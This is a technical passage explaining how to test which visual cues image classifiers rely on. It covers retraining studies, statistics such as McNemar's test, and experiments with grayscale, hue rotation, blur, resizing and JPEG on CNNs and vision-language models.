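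Estimating both properties from ordinary photographs, without an intervention, can be misleading. For a zebra detector, one could count how many striped animals it calls zebras, and how many of the animals it calls zebras have stripes. Both proportions could be 100% for a detector that relies on the mane and ignores the stripes, as long as every striped animal in the collection is a zebra. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes probabilities of this kind as relaxed versions of sufficiency and necessity, but notes that they fit poorly with intuitions about causes.

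### Two retraining studies

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, used retraining to find out what distinguishes YFCC, CC and DataComp, three huge collections of web images. They trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern CNN, to identify which collection an image came from, using a million images from each. It was correct for 82.0% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then trained the same kind of network from scratch for each transformation, after applying that transformation to all the images.

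| What was left of the images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0 |
| High frequencies only, in gray | 79.2 |
| Object contours drawn by a segmentation model | 73.2 |
| Low frequencies only, in gray | 70.4 |
| All pixels, in random order | 52.2 |
| Average color only | 48.5 |

The same information can appear in several rows, so these percentages are not shares of a total. Networks reached 79.2% accuracy with high frequencies alone and 70.4% with low frequencies alone, so the network trained on the original images could have used either or both. The table does show that the collections differ in all these respects. Even average color helps tell them apart, mainly because YFCC pictures are darker than the rest.

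*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to pictures that four image generators made from identical prompts. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch identified the generator of every test image, where guessing would give 25%. People were right only 62.61% of the time on an easier version with two generators, where guessing would give 50%. Peng and colleagues then cut the images into square patches, shuffled them, and trained and tested a new ResNet-50 on the shuffled images. Accuracy was 99.43% with patches 32 pixels wide, 97.02% with 16 pixels and 92.49% with 8 pixels.

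Small pieces of these pictures evidently carry most of the information about which generator made them. But this doesn't show that the first ResNet-50, which was trained on intact pictures, used those pieces or would have classified shuffled pictures accurately. A model that hasn't been retrained on shuffled images can do very badly on them. When Burgert and colleagues cut photographs of objects into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, a standard ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a retraining score clearly can't be used in place of a suppression score.

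Another experiment by Peng and colleagues shows the difference within one task. They measured 225 features of each image, such as the spread of its colors or the energy in each frequency band, and sorted them into seven categories. A small network trained on all the features identified the generator with 99.84% accuracy. New networks trained only on texture or only on frequency reached 99.76% and 99.67%. The researchers then tested the original network after swapping the values of one category among the test images. Its accuracy fell to 89.51% when they swapped texture but only to 99.31% when they swapped frequency. The frequency features contain nearly all the information needed to identify the generator, but the full network hardly depended on them.

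Another weakness of a retraining test is that the new model will use any information that survives, including kinds the experimenter overlooked. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that this happened with the web collections. The collections' images differ in original size, and resizing them to the network's input size leaves faint traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks on the same collections and gave them 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 pixels wide, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp.

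They also trained networks on residual images, made by shrinking each picture, enlarging it again and taking the difference from the original. These networks reached 88% to 89%, compared with 84% to 87% for networks trained on the pictures themselves. This result is weaker evidence than the one from the meaningless textures, because the difference also contains fine detail from the photograph, including the edges of objects. Peng and colleagues avoided this particular problem because all their generators produced images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

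### Running a test

The first step is to write down the hypothesis, including the result that would count against it. For example, the hypothesis might be that this classifier's accuracy will fall by at least ten points in grayscale, and by more for warblers than for gulls. A test that covers several cues, transformation strengths and classes will almost always show a drop somewhere, and without a written hypothesis it is easy to invent a reason for it afterward.

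The next step is to choose several strengths of the transformation, from a barely visible change to one that leaves the image almost unrecognizable. A single strength may be too weak to affect the cue, or so strong that it destroys everything else in the image too. Plotting accuracy against strength also shows whether the model fails gradually or all at once.

Strength becomes a harder problem when the aim is to compare two cues, because no setting of a blur is obviously equal to a setting of a patch shuffle. A larger drop may mean that the model relies more on that cue, or only that the transformation removed more information about the class. Jiang and colleagues tried to put different transformations on one scale. They computed a fixed set of simple image measurements and compared how far apart the categories lay with how widely the images within each category were spread. If $J$ is the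 ratio of the two, their index of damage is

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{transformed}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

If $J$ falls from 2.0 to 1.2, for example, the index is 0.4. At equal values of the index, all five CNNs that Jiang and colleagues tested kept less accuracy under blur than under a smooth warping of the image. They read this as stronger reliance on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found. Matching the index values can't fully explain the different result, since Jiang and colleagues also replaced patch shuffling with warping. At one representative setting of each transformation, before any matching, their CNNs already kept less accuracy under blur (68% on average) than under warping (72%). The index also depends on the chosen measurements, which may miss information that a network uses.

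The transformation should come before normalization, the step in which software rescales pixel values for the network. A common recipe for ImageNet models takes red, green and blue values from 0 to 1, subtracts 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and divides by a slightly different number for each channel. Someone who makes the three channels equal after this step gives the model a picture with a brownish tint, because three zeros stand for the color (0.485, 0.456, 0.406). It is also usually best to transform the image at the size the model receives, because a blur 4 pixels wide on a 1,024-pixel image is less than 1 pixel wide once the image has shrunk to 224.

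The next step is to look at a sample of the transformed images, including some from every class. This catches software errors, such as black borders or swapped color channels, and images in which even a person could no longer find the object. Burgert and colleagues showed their images to 20 people for 200 milliseconds each, with no one seeing two versions of the same picture. On the 6-by-6 shuffles, people kept 76% of their accuracy, so the images still contained much usable information.

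Looking at samples is not enough to show that the transformation weakened the intended cue and kept the others, so Burgert and colleagues compared each image with its original on four measures. For texture, they used the variation in brightness within small windows and the energy at high frequencies. For shape, they compared the edges in the two images and the directions in which brightness changed. A good texture filter should lower the texture measures and leave the shape measures high. Such measures can mislead, however. When Jiang and colleagues moved a picture sideways by five pixels, the shape scores dropped sharply, although the object's shape had not changed.

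Finally, it helps to break the results down by class and by subgroup. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied more on local shape than on texture in 88.0% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Reliance on local shape was unusually low for classes such as corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall, as one might expect given their distinctive surfaces. Results for single classes need caution because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so each image accounts for two percentage points.

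A small drop in overall accuracy can hide a much larger drop in one subgroup. Suppose a model reads 900 X-rays from one hospital and 100 from another, with 90% accuracy at both. If removing fine detail lowers accuracy to 50% at the second hospital and doesn't change it at the first, overall accuracy falls only to 86%.

### Retained accuracy and flips

The simplest score is retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the transformed images divided by accuracy on the originals. It can overstate how much ability a model kept, because it doesn't correct for guessing. Suppose a model that separates cats from dogs correctly classifies 95% of ordinary photographs and 60% of blurred ones. Its retained accuracy is 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, but tossing a coin for each blurred photograph would be right half the time and score 0.50/0.95, or 0.53.

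To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, Burgert and colleagues use a version that corrects for chance:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{A_{\text{transformed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

For the cats and dogs, this is (0.60 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50), or 0.22. A score of 1 means the model loses no accuracy, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. The correction hardly matters when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, chance is 0.1%, and a fall from 95% to 60% gives 0.63 with or without the correction.

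The usual value for chance is one divided by the number of classes, which assumes that the classes are about equally common. If 90% of the moles in a test set are benign, a model that always answers "benign" has 90% accuracy. With chance set at 50%, a fall from 95% to 90% would give a corrected score of 0.89, even if the model now answered "benign" every time. Averaging the accuracy of each class avoids this because every class then counts equally. The corrected score is also unstable for weak models. If a two-class model starts at 55%, each percentage point it loses lowers the score by 0.2.

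The rule for counting an answer as correct also affects the score. Burgert and colleagues at first required a probability above 0.5 for the right category. When they instead took the most probable category as the answer, the standard ResNet-50's score on the 6-by-6 shuffles rose from 0.28 to 0.36. The ranking of the cues did not change, but scores from studies with different rules aren't directly comparable.

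Accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. If blurring turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though 20 predictions have changed. The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes after the transformation. Because it ignores whether a label is correct, it also works on unlabeled photographs. The new labels are also worth recording. If a bird classifier labels most gray photographs "crow", it may have been using color to rule out crows.

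### A paired test

Some difference between two accuracies could be luck in the choice of test images. The right test for this uses the fact that the model saw each image twice, once in each version. Suppose the cat-and-dog test had 200 photographs:

| | Right when blurred | Wrong when blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 114 | 76 |
| Wrong originally | 6 | 4 |

The model was right about 190 originals and 120 blurred versions, which gives the 95% and 60% above. McNemar's test ignores the 118 images on which the outcome stayed the same. If blurring had no overall effect on accuracy, the remaining images should be about as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. With $b$ for right-to-wrong and $c$ for wrong-to-right, the test computes

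$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(76-6)^2}{76+6} \approx 59.8$$

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level, so luck is not a credible explanation here.

The test is more useful for small differences. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives two examples with 10,000 test cases and an accuracy difference of 0.1 percentage points. Both examples compare two models, but the calculation is the same for one model on two versions of each image. If the changes split 11 to 1, $\chi^2$ is 8.3 and a split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. If they split 25 to 15, $\chi^2$ is 2.5 and the probability is 11%.

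The formula is a poor approximation when $b$ and $c$ are small, so an exact calculation is better in that case. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), two methods differ on nine of 20 problems, with eight favoring one method and one favoring the other. The exact test gives the probability that nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly. Of the 512 possible sequences, 20 do, so the probability is 3.9%.

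A test that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated wastes information, because some items are easy or hard in both versions. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared paired and unpaired formulas on 40 comparisons between language models that had answered the same questions. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. For images, the saving from pairing depends on how closely the outcomes on the two versions agree.

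McNemar's test assumes that the images are independent, which is false for frames of one video or several scans of one patient. On one leaderboard, Kotawala found that four of nine differences between neighboring models were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. Accounting for related questions, grouped by subject, raised this to six. Testing many things at once is also a problem, because separate tests on 1,000 classes at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms even if the transformation did nothing. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but it makes the tests miss more real effects.

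In a retraining test, chance also affects the training itself, so two runs on the same images produce different models. McNemar's test on one pair of models can't measure this variation, so Zeng and colleagues repeated their sampling and training three times. For a fixed model, a significant result shows that the transformation changed its accuracy, but not whether this happened because the model lost a cue it relied on or because it was given an unfamiliar kind of image.

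## Removing or changing color

Software can remove color from a photograph pixel by pixel, without moving or blurring anything, so color might seem to be the easiest cue to suppress cleanly. The standard method is conversion to grayscale, which replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted sum:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

Green has the largest weight because people see green light as brighter than red or blue light of the same power. A network built for color images still needs three input channels, so testers copy $Y$ into all three.

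The weighted sum can delete an edge along with the color. Suppose a berry is pure red, (255, 0, 0) on a scale from 0 to 255, and the leaf behind it is dark green, (0, 130, 0). The berry's gray value is 0.299 × 255 and the leaf's is 0.587 × 130. Both are about 76, so the berry's outline disappears. If a classifier then fails to recognize the berry, it may have needed either the color or the outline. Repeating the test with different weights can help distinguish these explanations. With a weight of one-third for every channel, the berry becomes 85 and the leaf 43, so the outline returns without the color. If accuracy recovers, at least part of the drop came from the missing outline.

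### What each operation does to a pixel

The table applies the common operations to the berry, the leaf and a white petal.

| Operation | Berry | Leaf | Petal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (255, 0, 0) | (0, 130, 0) | (255, 255, 255) |
| Grayscale | (76, 76, 76) | (76, 76, 76) | unchanged |
| Desaturation by half | (166, 38, 38) | (38, 103, 38) | unchanged |
| Channel permutation | (0, 0, 255) | (130, 0, 0) | unchanged |
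| Hue rotation by 180° | (0, 255, 255) | (130, 0, 130) | unchanged |
| Red channel set to zero | (0, 0, 0) | unchanged | (0, 255, 255) |
| Red channel set to its mean | (124, 0, 0) | (124, 130, 0) | (124, 255, 255) |

Desaturation mixes each pixel with its gray value, so it can weaken color in steps. The result depends on the software's method. Some programs use HSV, which describes a pixel by its hue (an angle on the color wheel), saturation and value (the largest of its three channels). Setting saturation to zero in HSV turns a pure red berry white, because its largest channel is 255 and the other two are raised to match.

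Channel permutation reorders the three color channels. The version in the table moves green values into the red channel, blue into green and red into blue, which produces a blue berry on a red leaf. Hue rotation adds an angle to every pixel's hue, and this permutation is the same as a 240° rotation in HSV. Both operations leave white, gray and black unchanged. Both are also reversible apart from rounding, so different colors stay different and no edge disappears completely.

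Hue rotations do change brightness, however. The berry and leaf started with the same gray value, but after the 180° rotation their values are 179 and 54, so even a network that responded only to brightness would receive a different image. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) includes a network trained on grayscale images in its hue-shift curves. Such a network is a useful reference because it cannot have learned what color objects normally are.

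Ablating a channel means replacing all its values with a constant. Setting the red channel to zero turns the berry black and the petal cyan, so it darkens some objects and tints others. Setting it to its average over the training images, about 124 for ImageNet, keeps overall brightness closer to normal but still tints the petal. Setting the channel to zero after normalization has the same effect as using the average. In either case, the other two channels still contain color differences, so the test measures dependence on one channel and can't show that a network ignores color.

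Color jitter, mainly a training technique, randomly changes an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. It is hard to interpret as a test of color reliance, because a drop in accuracy could come from the changes in brightness or contrast.

Converting a picture to grayscale does not remove all information about color. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) collected pictures of 708 kinds of object that have a typical color, such as bananas. They trained linear classifiers to predict that color from the internal features of vision networks, then tested the classifiers on kinds of object they had not been trained on. With features from DINOv2-B, a vision transformer trained without labels, accuracy was 77.0% for color pictures and 48.6% for gray ones, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common color.

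Brightness accounted for some of this, since accuracy fell to 43.8% when Chen and colleagues also evened out the distribution of brightness in each gray picture. They then converted pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue strawberry, to gray. Across five networks, the classifiers could still predict an object's typical color, but they predicted its altered color little better than chance. The networks therefore kept their learned associations between objects and colors even when grayscale removed the color from the picture.

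### Absent color and wrong color

Turning a picture of a strawberry gray removes the color evidence, while coloring the strawberry blue adds evidence against the right label. If a classifier does well on gray pictures but fails on wrongly colored ones, it can recognize objects without color but still uses color when it is present. If it also fails on gray pictures, it may depend on color even in ordinary photographs, though the failure could also result from lost edges or an unfamiliar kind of image.

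Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, took this comparison from experimental psychology. In the studies they cite, people named objects fastest in their usual colors, more slowly in gray and slowest in wrong colors. The effect was strong for natural objects such as fruit and weak for manufactured ones such as airplanes.

Singh and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on images in their original colors. They tested it on the originals, on grayscale versions and on "incongruent" versions made with the channel permutation described above. Three of their six datasets contain many kinds of object, and the other three cover 200 bird species (CUB-200), 102 kinds of flower, and 37 breeds of cat and dog. They trained some networks from scratch and fine-tuned others that were pretrained on ImageNet. The table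 gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Scratch: original | Gray | Incongruent | Pretrained: original | Gray | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 22.9 | 61.4 | 34.1 | 31.5 |
| STL-10 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 52.5 | 88.1 | 80.6 | 73.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.9 | 19.4 | 15.5 | 47.5 | 24.4 | 22.0 |
| Birds | 61.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 77.4 | 31.0 | 17.6 |
| Flowers | 92.0 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 97.4 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
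| Pets | 68.6 | 47.8 | 31.8 | 88.5 | 72.1 | 61.6 |

(The paper labels the Tiny ImageNet results "STL-10", apparently by mistake.)

Accuracy was highest with the original colors and lowest with wrong colors every time, but the size of the drop varied widely. On grayscale images, the networks trained from scratch kept 91% of their accuracy on STL-10 but only 18% on flowers. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern with three other architectures, including a BagNet limited to patches 9 pixels wide, and concluded that the dataset matters more than the architecture. They suggest that the number of classes may play a part, since STL-10 has only ten. Similarity between classes seems at least as likely an explanation, because related birds often share a body shape but differ in plumage.

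Pretraining reduced the dependence on color. Retained accuracy on grayscale images rose from 18% to 67% for flowers and from 20% to 40% for birds, but hardly changed for STL-10. The flower dataset has only about 6,000 training images, and color may be the easiest cue for a network trained from scratch to learn from so few. A pretrained network already has features for shape and texture as well.

It is less clear why wrong colors reduced accuracy more than removing color did. Singh and colleagues measured how much each transformation changed the images by comparing the histograms of values in each channel before and after. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they differ, and averaged it over channels and images. For STL-10 the distance was 0.06 for grayscale, 0.1 for permuted channels and 0.3 for photographic negatives, which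 some earlier studies had used. By this measure, permuting the channels changes the images much less than a negative does, but more than grayscale does. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why accuracy was consistently higher in gray. The wrong colors may have misled the networks, or the permuted images may just have been less like the training images.

The histogram distances can't settle this, because a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. Shuffling all the pixels of a photograph would destroy the picture but give a distance of zero. The distances also don't predict on which datasets networks lose the most accuracy. Tiny ImageNet has the same distances as STL-10 for grayscale and permutation, yet networks trained on it from scratch kept only 47% of their accuracy on grayscale images.

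### Why a network trained with color jitter may pass

Many training recipes include color jitter, so a network may already have been trained on images with shifted colors. If its accuracy stays high under a hue rotation, it may have learned to ignore color, or it may have learned to handle shifted colors while still using color in some other way.

Singh and colleagues' results include a good example of the second possibility. They fine-tuned some networks on images with color jitter and randomly permuted color channels, then fine-tuned them again on the originals. On birds, accuracy was 71.5% with the original colors and 69.9% with permuted ones, so by the wrong-color test these networks hardly relied on color. But accuracy fell to 45.4% on gray images. Networks usually do worse with wrong colors than in gray, but these did worse in gray on all six datasets. They no longer needed each bird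 to have its normal colors, but they may still have needed the boundaries between colors, which permutation keeps and conversion to gray can remove. Gray images may also have been less familiar to them than permuted ones.

Jitter can also make a network discard color. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on unlabeled pictures with different strengths of jitter. Features that contained less information about color gave lower accuracy on flowers and food. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) makes the same point about birds and vegetables, but notes that ignoring color helps with recognizing vehicles, which come in any color. It instead proposes varying colors only as natural changes in lighting do.

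Before running a color test, it is worth checking which color changes the training recipe included and adding at least one other to the test.

### ImageNet classifiers from 2017 to 2026

An early comparison of networks with people found that removing color had only small effects. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) showed people photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of 16 broad categories, such as "bear" or "boat". Grayscale lowered accuracy by an average of 4.81% for three networks of the time (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) and 1.88% for people. The drop was statistically significant for every network but not, on average, for people. However, the study tested only three people, and few of the categories depend on color the way bird species do.

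Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, laid translucent tints over 50,000 ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 85.8% to between 79% and 83% with black, gray or white overlays, but to 51.7% with pure green and 49.3% with magenta. The neutral overlays reduce contrast without adding a hue, so lost contrast explains little of the drop with green and magenta. Hu and Shi suspect that the training set contains too many green pictures, but that would not explain why magenta, the opposite of green, did about as much harm.

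Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, rotated the hue of ImageNet pictures in steps of 36° and tested nine ResNet-34 networks trained in different ways. Some had learned by imitating the predictions of a "teacher" network. One teacher worked with recordings from an event camera, which records changes in brightness but not color. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the networks. The paper's hue averages include the unrotated pictures, but the averages in the last column leave them out.

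| Training | Original | Gray | Average of nine rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| With random noise | 74.4 | 63.3 | 61.3 |
| With style-transferred pictures | 72.2 | 62.5 | 61.2 |
| Adversarial | 66.0 | 49.5 | 48.9 |
| Event-camera teacher and ordinary labels | 69.7 | 64.6 | 64.9 |
| Event-camera teacher only | 53.5 | 52.6 | 52.3 |

The ordinary network kept about 85% of its accuracy on gray images, a larger share than most of Singh and colleagues' networks kept, but it still lost 11 percentage points. Its accuracy dropped sharply at certain angles of hue rotation, so an average across angles hides these drops and a test at a single angle could be misleading. Rotations of equal size also do not produce equal changes in color. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) reports that how closely networks match people in telling colors apart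 varies around the color wheel, and that the match is consistently poor for blues.

Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors, produced the largest drop under hue rotation. Kihara and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that it makes networks rely less on fine texture and therefore more on color. The adversarially trained network also had the strongest preference for shape over texture of the nine networks. Training on style-transferred pictures doubled the preference for shape compared with the ordinary network, but barely changed the results for color. A network that prefers shape to texture can therefore still depend heavily on color.

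The network that learned only from the event-camera teacher kept 98% of its accuracy when the pictures were turned gray. It was still less accurate on gray pictures than the ordinary network, because it was much less accurate on color ones. Accuracy on gray pictures is therefore the measure to use when choosing a classifier for gray photographs, but the share of accuracy retained better indicates how much a network relies on color.

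### Vision-language models

The result of a color test on a vision-language model depends on the question as well as the picture. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 vision-language models, including GPT-4o and others that newer models have since replaced. In one part, the researchers asked questions unrelated to color and rotated hues by 90°, 180° or 270° in the whole picture, in the object concerned or in the largest unrelated region. A model got credit for a picture only if it answered correctly for the original and all of its recolored versions, of which there were up to nine. InternVL2.5-78B had the best score, 86.2%, while GPT-4o scored 46.2%, or 69.9% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. This score mixes dependence on color with ordinary mistakes, because a model gets no credit for giving the same wrong answer to every version, even though recoloring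 didn't change its answer.

Liang and colleagues also converted pictures to gray for questions that did involve color. Accuracy fell on most tasks, as expected when the answer depends on color, but most models improved on optical illusions and camouflaged animals. Like a drop in accuracy, this improvement is evidence that the models were using color, which had lowered their accuracy on these tasks.

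Written words can interfere with a color test. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) gave CLIP a version of the Stroop test, using color names written in letters of a different color, and asked for the color of the letters. On a white background, CLIP chose the color of the letters for 16.7% of images and the written word for 81.1%. In a separate test with simple shapes, it almost never chose "white", "gray" or "black" if another color was present. When a white, gray or black object appeared on a colored background, CLIP named the object's color correctly only 0.15% of the time, even though the caption specified the object.

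Arias and colleagues also ran a suppression test on individual units in CLIP, rather than on its final answer. For each unit, they took the 100 image patches that activated it most, turned them gray, and measured how much the unit's response changed. CLIP had somewhat fewer color-selective units than object classifiers usually do, possibly because it had also learned to read text.

Color can affect how a model interprets text. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) made images of 100 short texts that mixed positive and negative words. They colored either the positive or the negative words and asked four models whether each text was positive (scored as 1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). Qwen2-VL-7B's average score rose by up to 0.42 when the positive words were green or blue, and fell by up to 0.48 when the negative words were red. For one version of LLaVA, another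 open model, the largest shifts were only 0.03 up and 0.01 down.

These are the largest shifts among 36 color conditions, so the typical effect is smaller. Colored words also stand out from the black text around them, and Ide and colleagues did not match the hues for visibility, so it is hard to separate the effect of red's associations from that of emphasis. The effect also depended on the layout. In longer texts with the positive words in one half and the negative words in the other, color made no difference to Qwen2-VL-7B, whose answers always matched the second half.

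### Faces in grayscale

Color matters very little in face recognition. Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023), in *What's color got to do with it?*, used a network trained on color photographs to compare pairs of faces, first in color and then in gray. The network's similarity scores for the color and gray versions had a correlation of about 0.97. The scores also showed no consistent shift in either direction, which a high correlation alone would not rule out. This held for all four demographic groups in the study (Black and white men and women) and for a commercial system.

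Bhatta and colleagues retrained networks on gray faces and tested them on mostly color ones. With one common training method, switching from color to gray training images changed average accuracy on five benchmarks from 96.38% to 96.13% for ResNet-18, from 97.28% to 97.19% for ResNet-50 and from 97.45% to 97.48% for ResNet-101. Only the ResNet-18 difference was statistically significant. A standard retraining test would also use gray images for testing, but these results show that a deep network can learn to recognize faces from gray images alone.

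The color networks probably made little use of color because it is a poor guide to who someone is. The researchers took ten photographs each of up to 200 people and computed the average skin color in each photograph. As the number of people grew, the photograph with the closest skin color was hardly more likely than chance to show the same person, because lighting and cameras change skin color so much between pictures. A less likely explanation is that the networks learned to ignore color from black-and-white photographs in their training data. In three popular collections of faces, between 34% and 60% of the people have at least one such photograph, but the retraining comparison had already excluded these photographs, and the results were still nearly the same.

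When Bhatta and colleagues cut the first layer of a ResNet-50 from 64 filters to one, the remaining filter learned to do roughly what the grayscale formula does. Average accuracy was 97.25%, compared with 97.28% for the full network. Removing color can lower accuracy in tasks where color carries more information, as with birds and flowers, and as Burgert and colleagues found for medical images.

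## Lowering resolution, blurring and compressing

Blurring a picture, shrinking and re-enlarging it, or saving it as a JPEG removes fine detail and keeps coarse color, roughly the opposite of converting it to gray. All three are convenient suppression tests because they are easy to apply at many strengths. They remove different detail, though, and resizing and JPEG compression can add patterns that weren't in the original.

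### Gaussian blur

A Gaussian blur multiplies the amplitude of every grating in an image by a factor that depends only on the grating's frequency. For a blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, on an image $N$ pixels wide, the factor at $u$ cycles per image is

$$H(u) = \exp\left(-\frac{2\pi^2\sigma^2u^2}{N^2}\right)$$

This is the blur's transfer function. It equals 1 at zero frequency, so average brightness doesn't change, and it is always positive, so stripes get fainter without moving. Setting it to one-half and solving for $u$ gives the frequency at which half the amplitude is left:

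$$u_{1/2} = \frac{N}{\pi\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}} \approx 0.187\,\frac{N}{\sigma}$$

For a blur of 2.5 pixels on a 224-pixel image, this is about 17 cycles per image. Doubling the blur halves the frequency.

| Cycles per image | Pixels per cycle | Amplitude left after a 2.5-pixel blur |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32 | 89% |
| 14 | 16 | 62% |
| 28 | 8 | 15% |
| 56 | 4 | 0.04% |

After this blur, the zebra from the first section, with 7 stripe cycles per image, keeps 89% of its main stripe pattern. A model can still use that texture, so a good score shows only that the model doesn't need finer detail. A poor score could come from the loss of fine detail or from the softer outlines.

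The blur can also be weaker than expected from the $\sigma$ in the code. Many functions also take a kernel size, the width of the grid of weights, and cut off the Gaussian outside it. With $\sigma$ at 2.5 and a kernel only 5 pixels wide, the half-amplitude frequency is about 29 cycles per image instead of 17.

### Shrinking and enlarging

Shrinking a 224-pixel image to, say, 64 pixels and enlarging it again also removes fine detail. A row of 64 pixels can hold at most 32 cycles, and enlarging cannot bring back anything finer. Copying the nearest pixel when enlarging produces small squares with sharp edges, while bilinear and bicubic interpolation blend neighboring pixels and give a smooth result.

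Resizing software differs in how it handles detail above the limit. A good resizing function averages over a neighborhood before it samples. If it samples without averaging, aliasing turns a grating of 40 cycles per image into one of 24 (64 minus 40), so fine fur can become coarse stripes that are not in the original image. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) found that the Python library PIL widened its filter to suit the reduction, while other libraries did not by default, even for a method with the same name, such as "bicubic". A resizing test that used one of those libraries with its default settings would both remove fine texture and add false texture.

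An ideal resize to 64 pixels would keep everything up to 32 cycles per image. The 2.5-pixel blur removes over a third of the amplitude at 14 cycles and leaves only 8% at 32 cycles. Real resizing filters cut off more gradually, but the blur still removes more medium-sized detail.

### JPEG

JPEG compression does more than low-pass filter an image. It first separates brightness from color and commonly halves the resolution of the color part in each direction. It then cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It divides the strength of each pattern by an entry in a quantization table and rounds the result to a whole number. If two patterns both have a strength of 23, one with a table entry of 10 is stored as 2 and decodes to 20, while one with an entry of 60 is stored as 0 and disappears. Tables usually have larger entries for finer patterns,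 and a lower quality setting raises the entries, so fine detail disappears first.

Because the software rounds each block separately, brightness can jump at the borders between blocks. On a 224-pixel image, these borders form a grid with 28 cells across, which adds energy at 28 cycles per image and at multiples of 28. A network may therefore do badly on heavily compressed pictures because the fur detail is gone or because the grid affects its output. JPEG can also blur color edges. The red berry and green leaf in the previous section had the same gray value, so the outline between them exists only in the color part, which JPEG often stores at half resolution.

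Most photographs in public datasets are already JPEGs, so the "original" images in a test are usually compressed. Saving an image as a JPEG again adds a second round of rounding. This happens even at the same quality setting if someone has resized or cropped the image in between, because the new compression blocks no longer line up with the old ones.

### Small inputs and small objects

If the 64-pixel image is given to the network without being enlarged, which many CNNs allow, every object covers fewer pixels. A network that has learned what a dog looks like at one size may not recognize it at another.

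The classic study of this problem is *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019). Training software usually crops a random region from each photograph and resizes it to 224 pixels, which tends to magnify the object. Testing software takes a large region from the center. Touvron and colleagues calculated that, with standard settings, an object appears on average 0.80 times as large in testing as in training. They then tested a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on images of other sizes.

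| Input width (pixels) | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 29.4 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 76.6 |

The best test size in the table is larger than the training size, probably because it brings objects closer to the size the network had learned. Larger images also contain more detail, which alone could explain the gain. The paper's experiment with a fixed test size of 224 pixels is better evidence for the object-size explanation, because training at 160 pixels gave better results than training at 224.

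At 64 pixels, objects appear less than a quarter as large as in training. The network's last grid of features also shrinks, from 7 by 7 cells to 2 by 2. The network averages each feature over this grid before it picks a label, and with so few cells, the share of averages that are exactly zero rises from 0.5% to 29.8%. The drop in accuracy from 77.0% to 29.4% therefore reflects small objects and unfamiliar feature values as well as lost detail, so it doesn't show how much the network relies on fine detail. Enlarging the image again before the test removes the effects of object size and unfamiliar feature values. Some models' preprocessing does this automatically, so it is worth checking what size reaches the network.

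### A blurred CLIP makes more human mistakes

A resizing step like this seems to have produced a well-known result about generative models. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, turned three text-to-image models into classifiers. For two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added noise to a test picture, had the model remove the noise once for each possible label (with the prompt "A bad photo of a dog", for example), and chose the label whose result was closest to the original. On cue-conflict images, Imagen's shape bias (its share of shape answers) was 99%, compared with an average of 96% for people and 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

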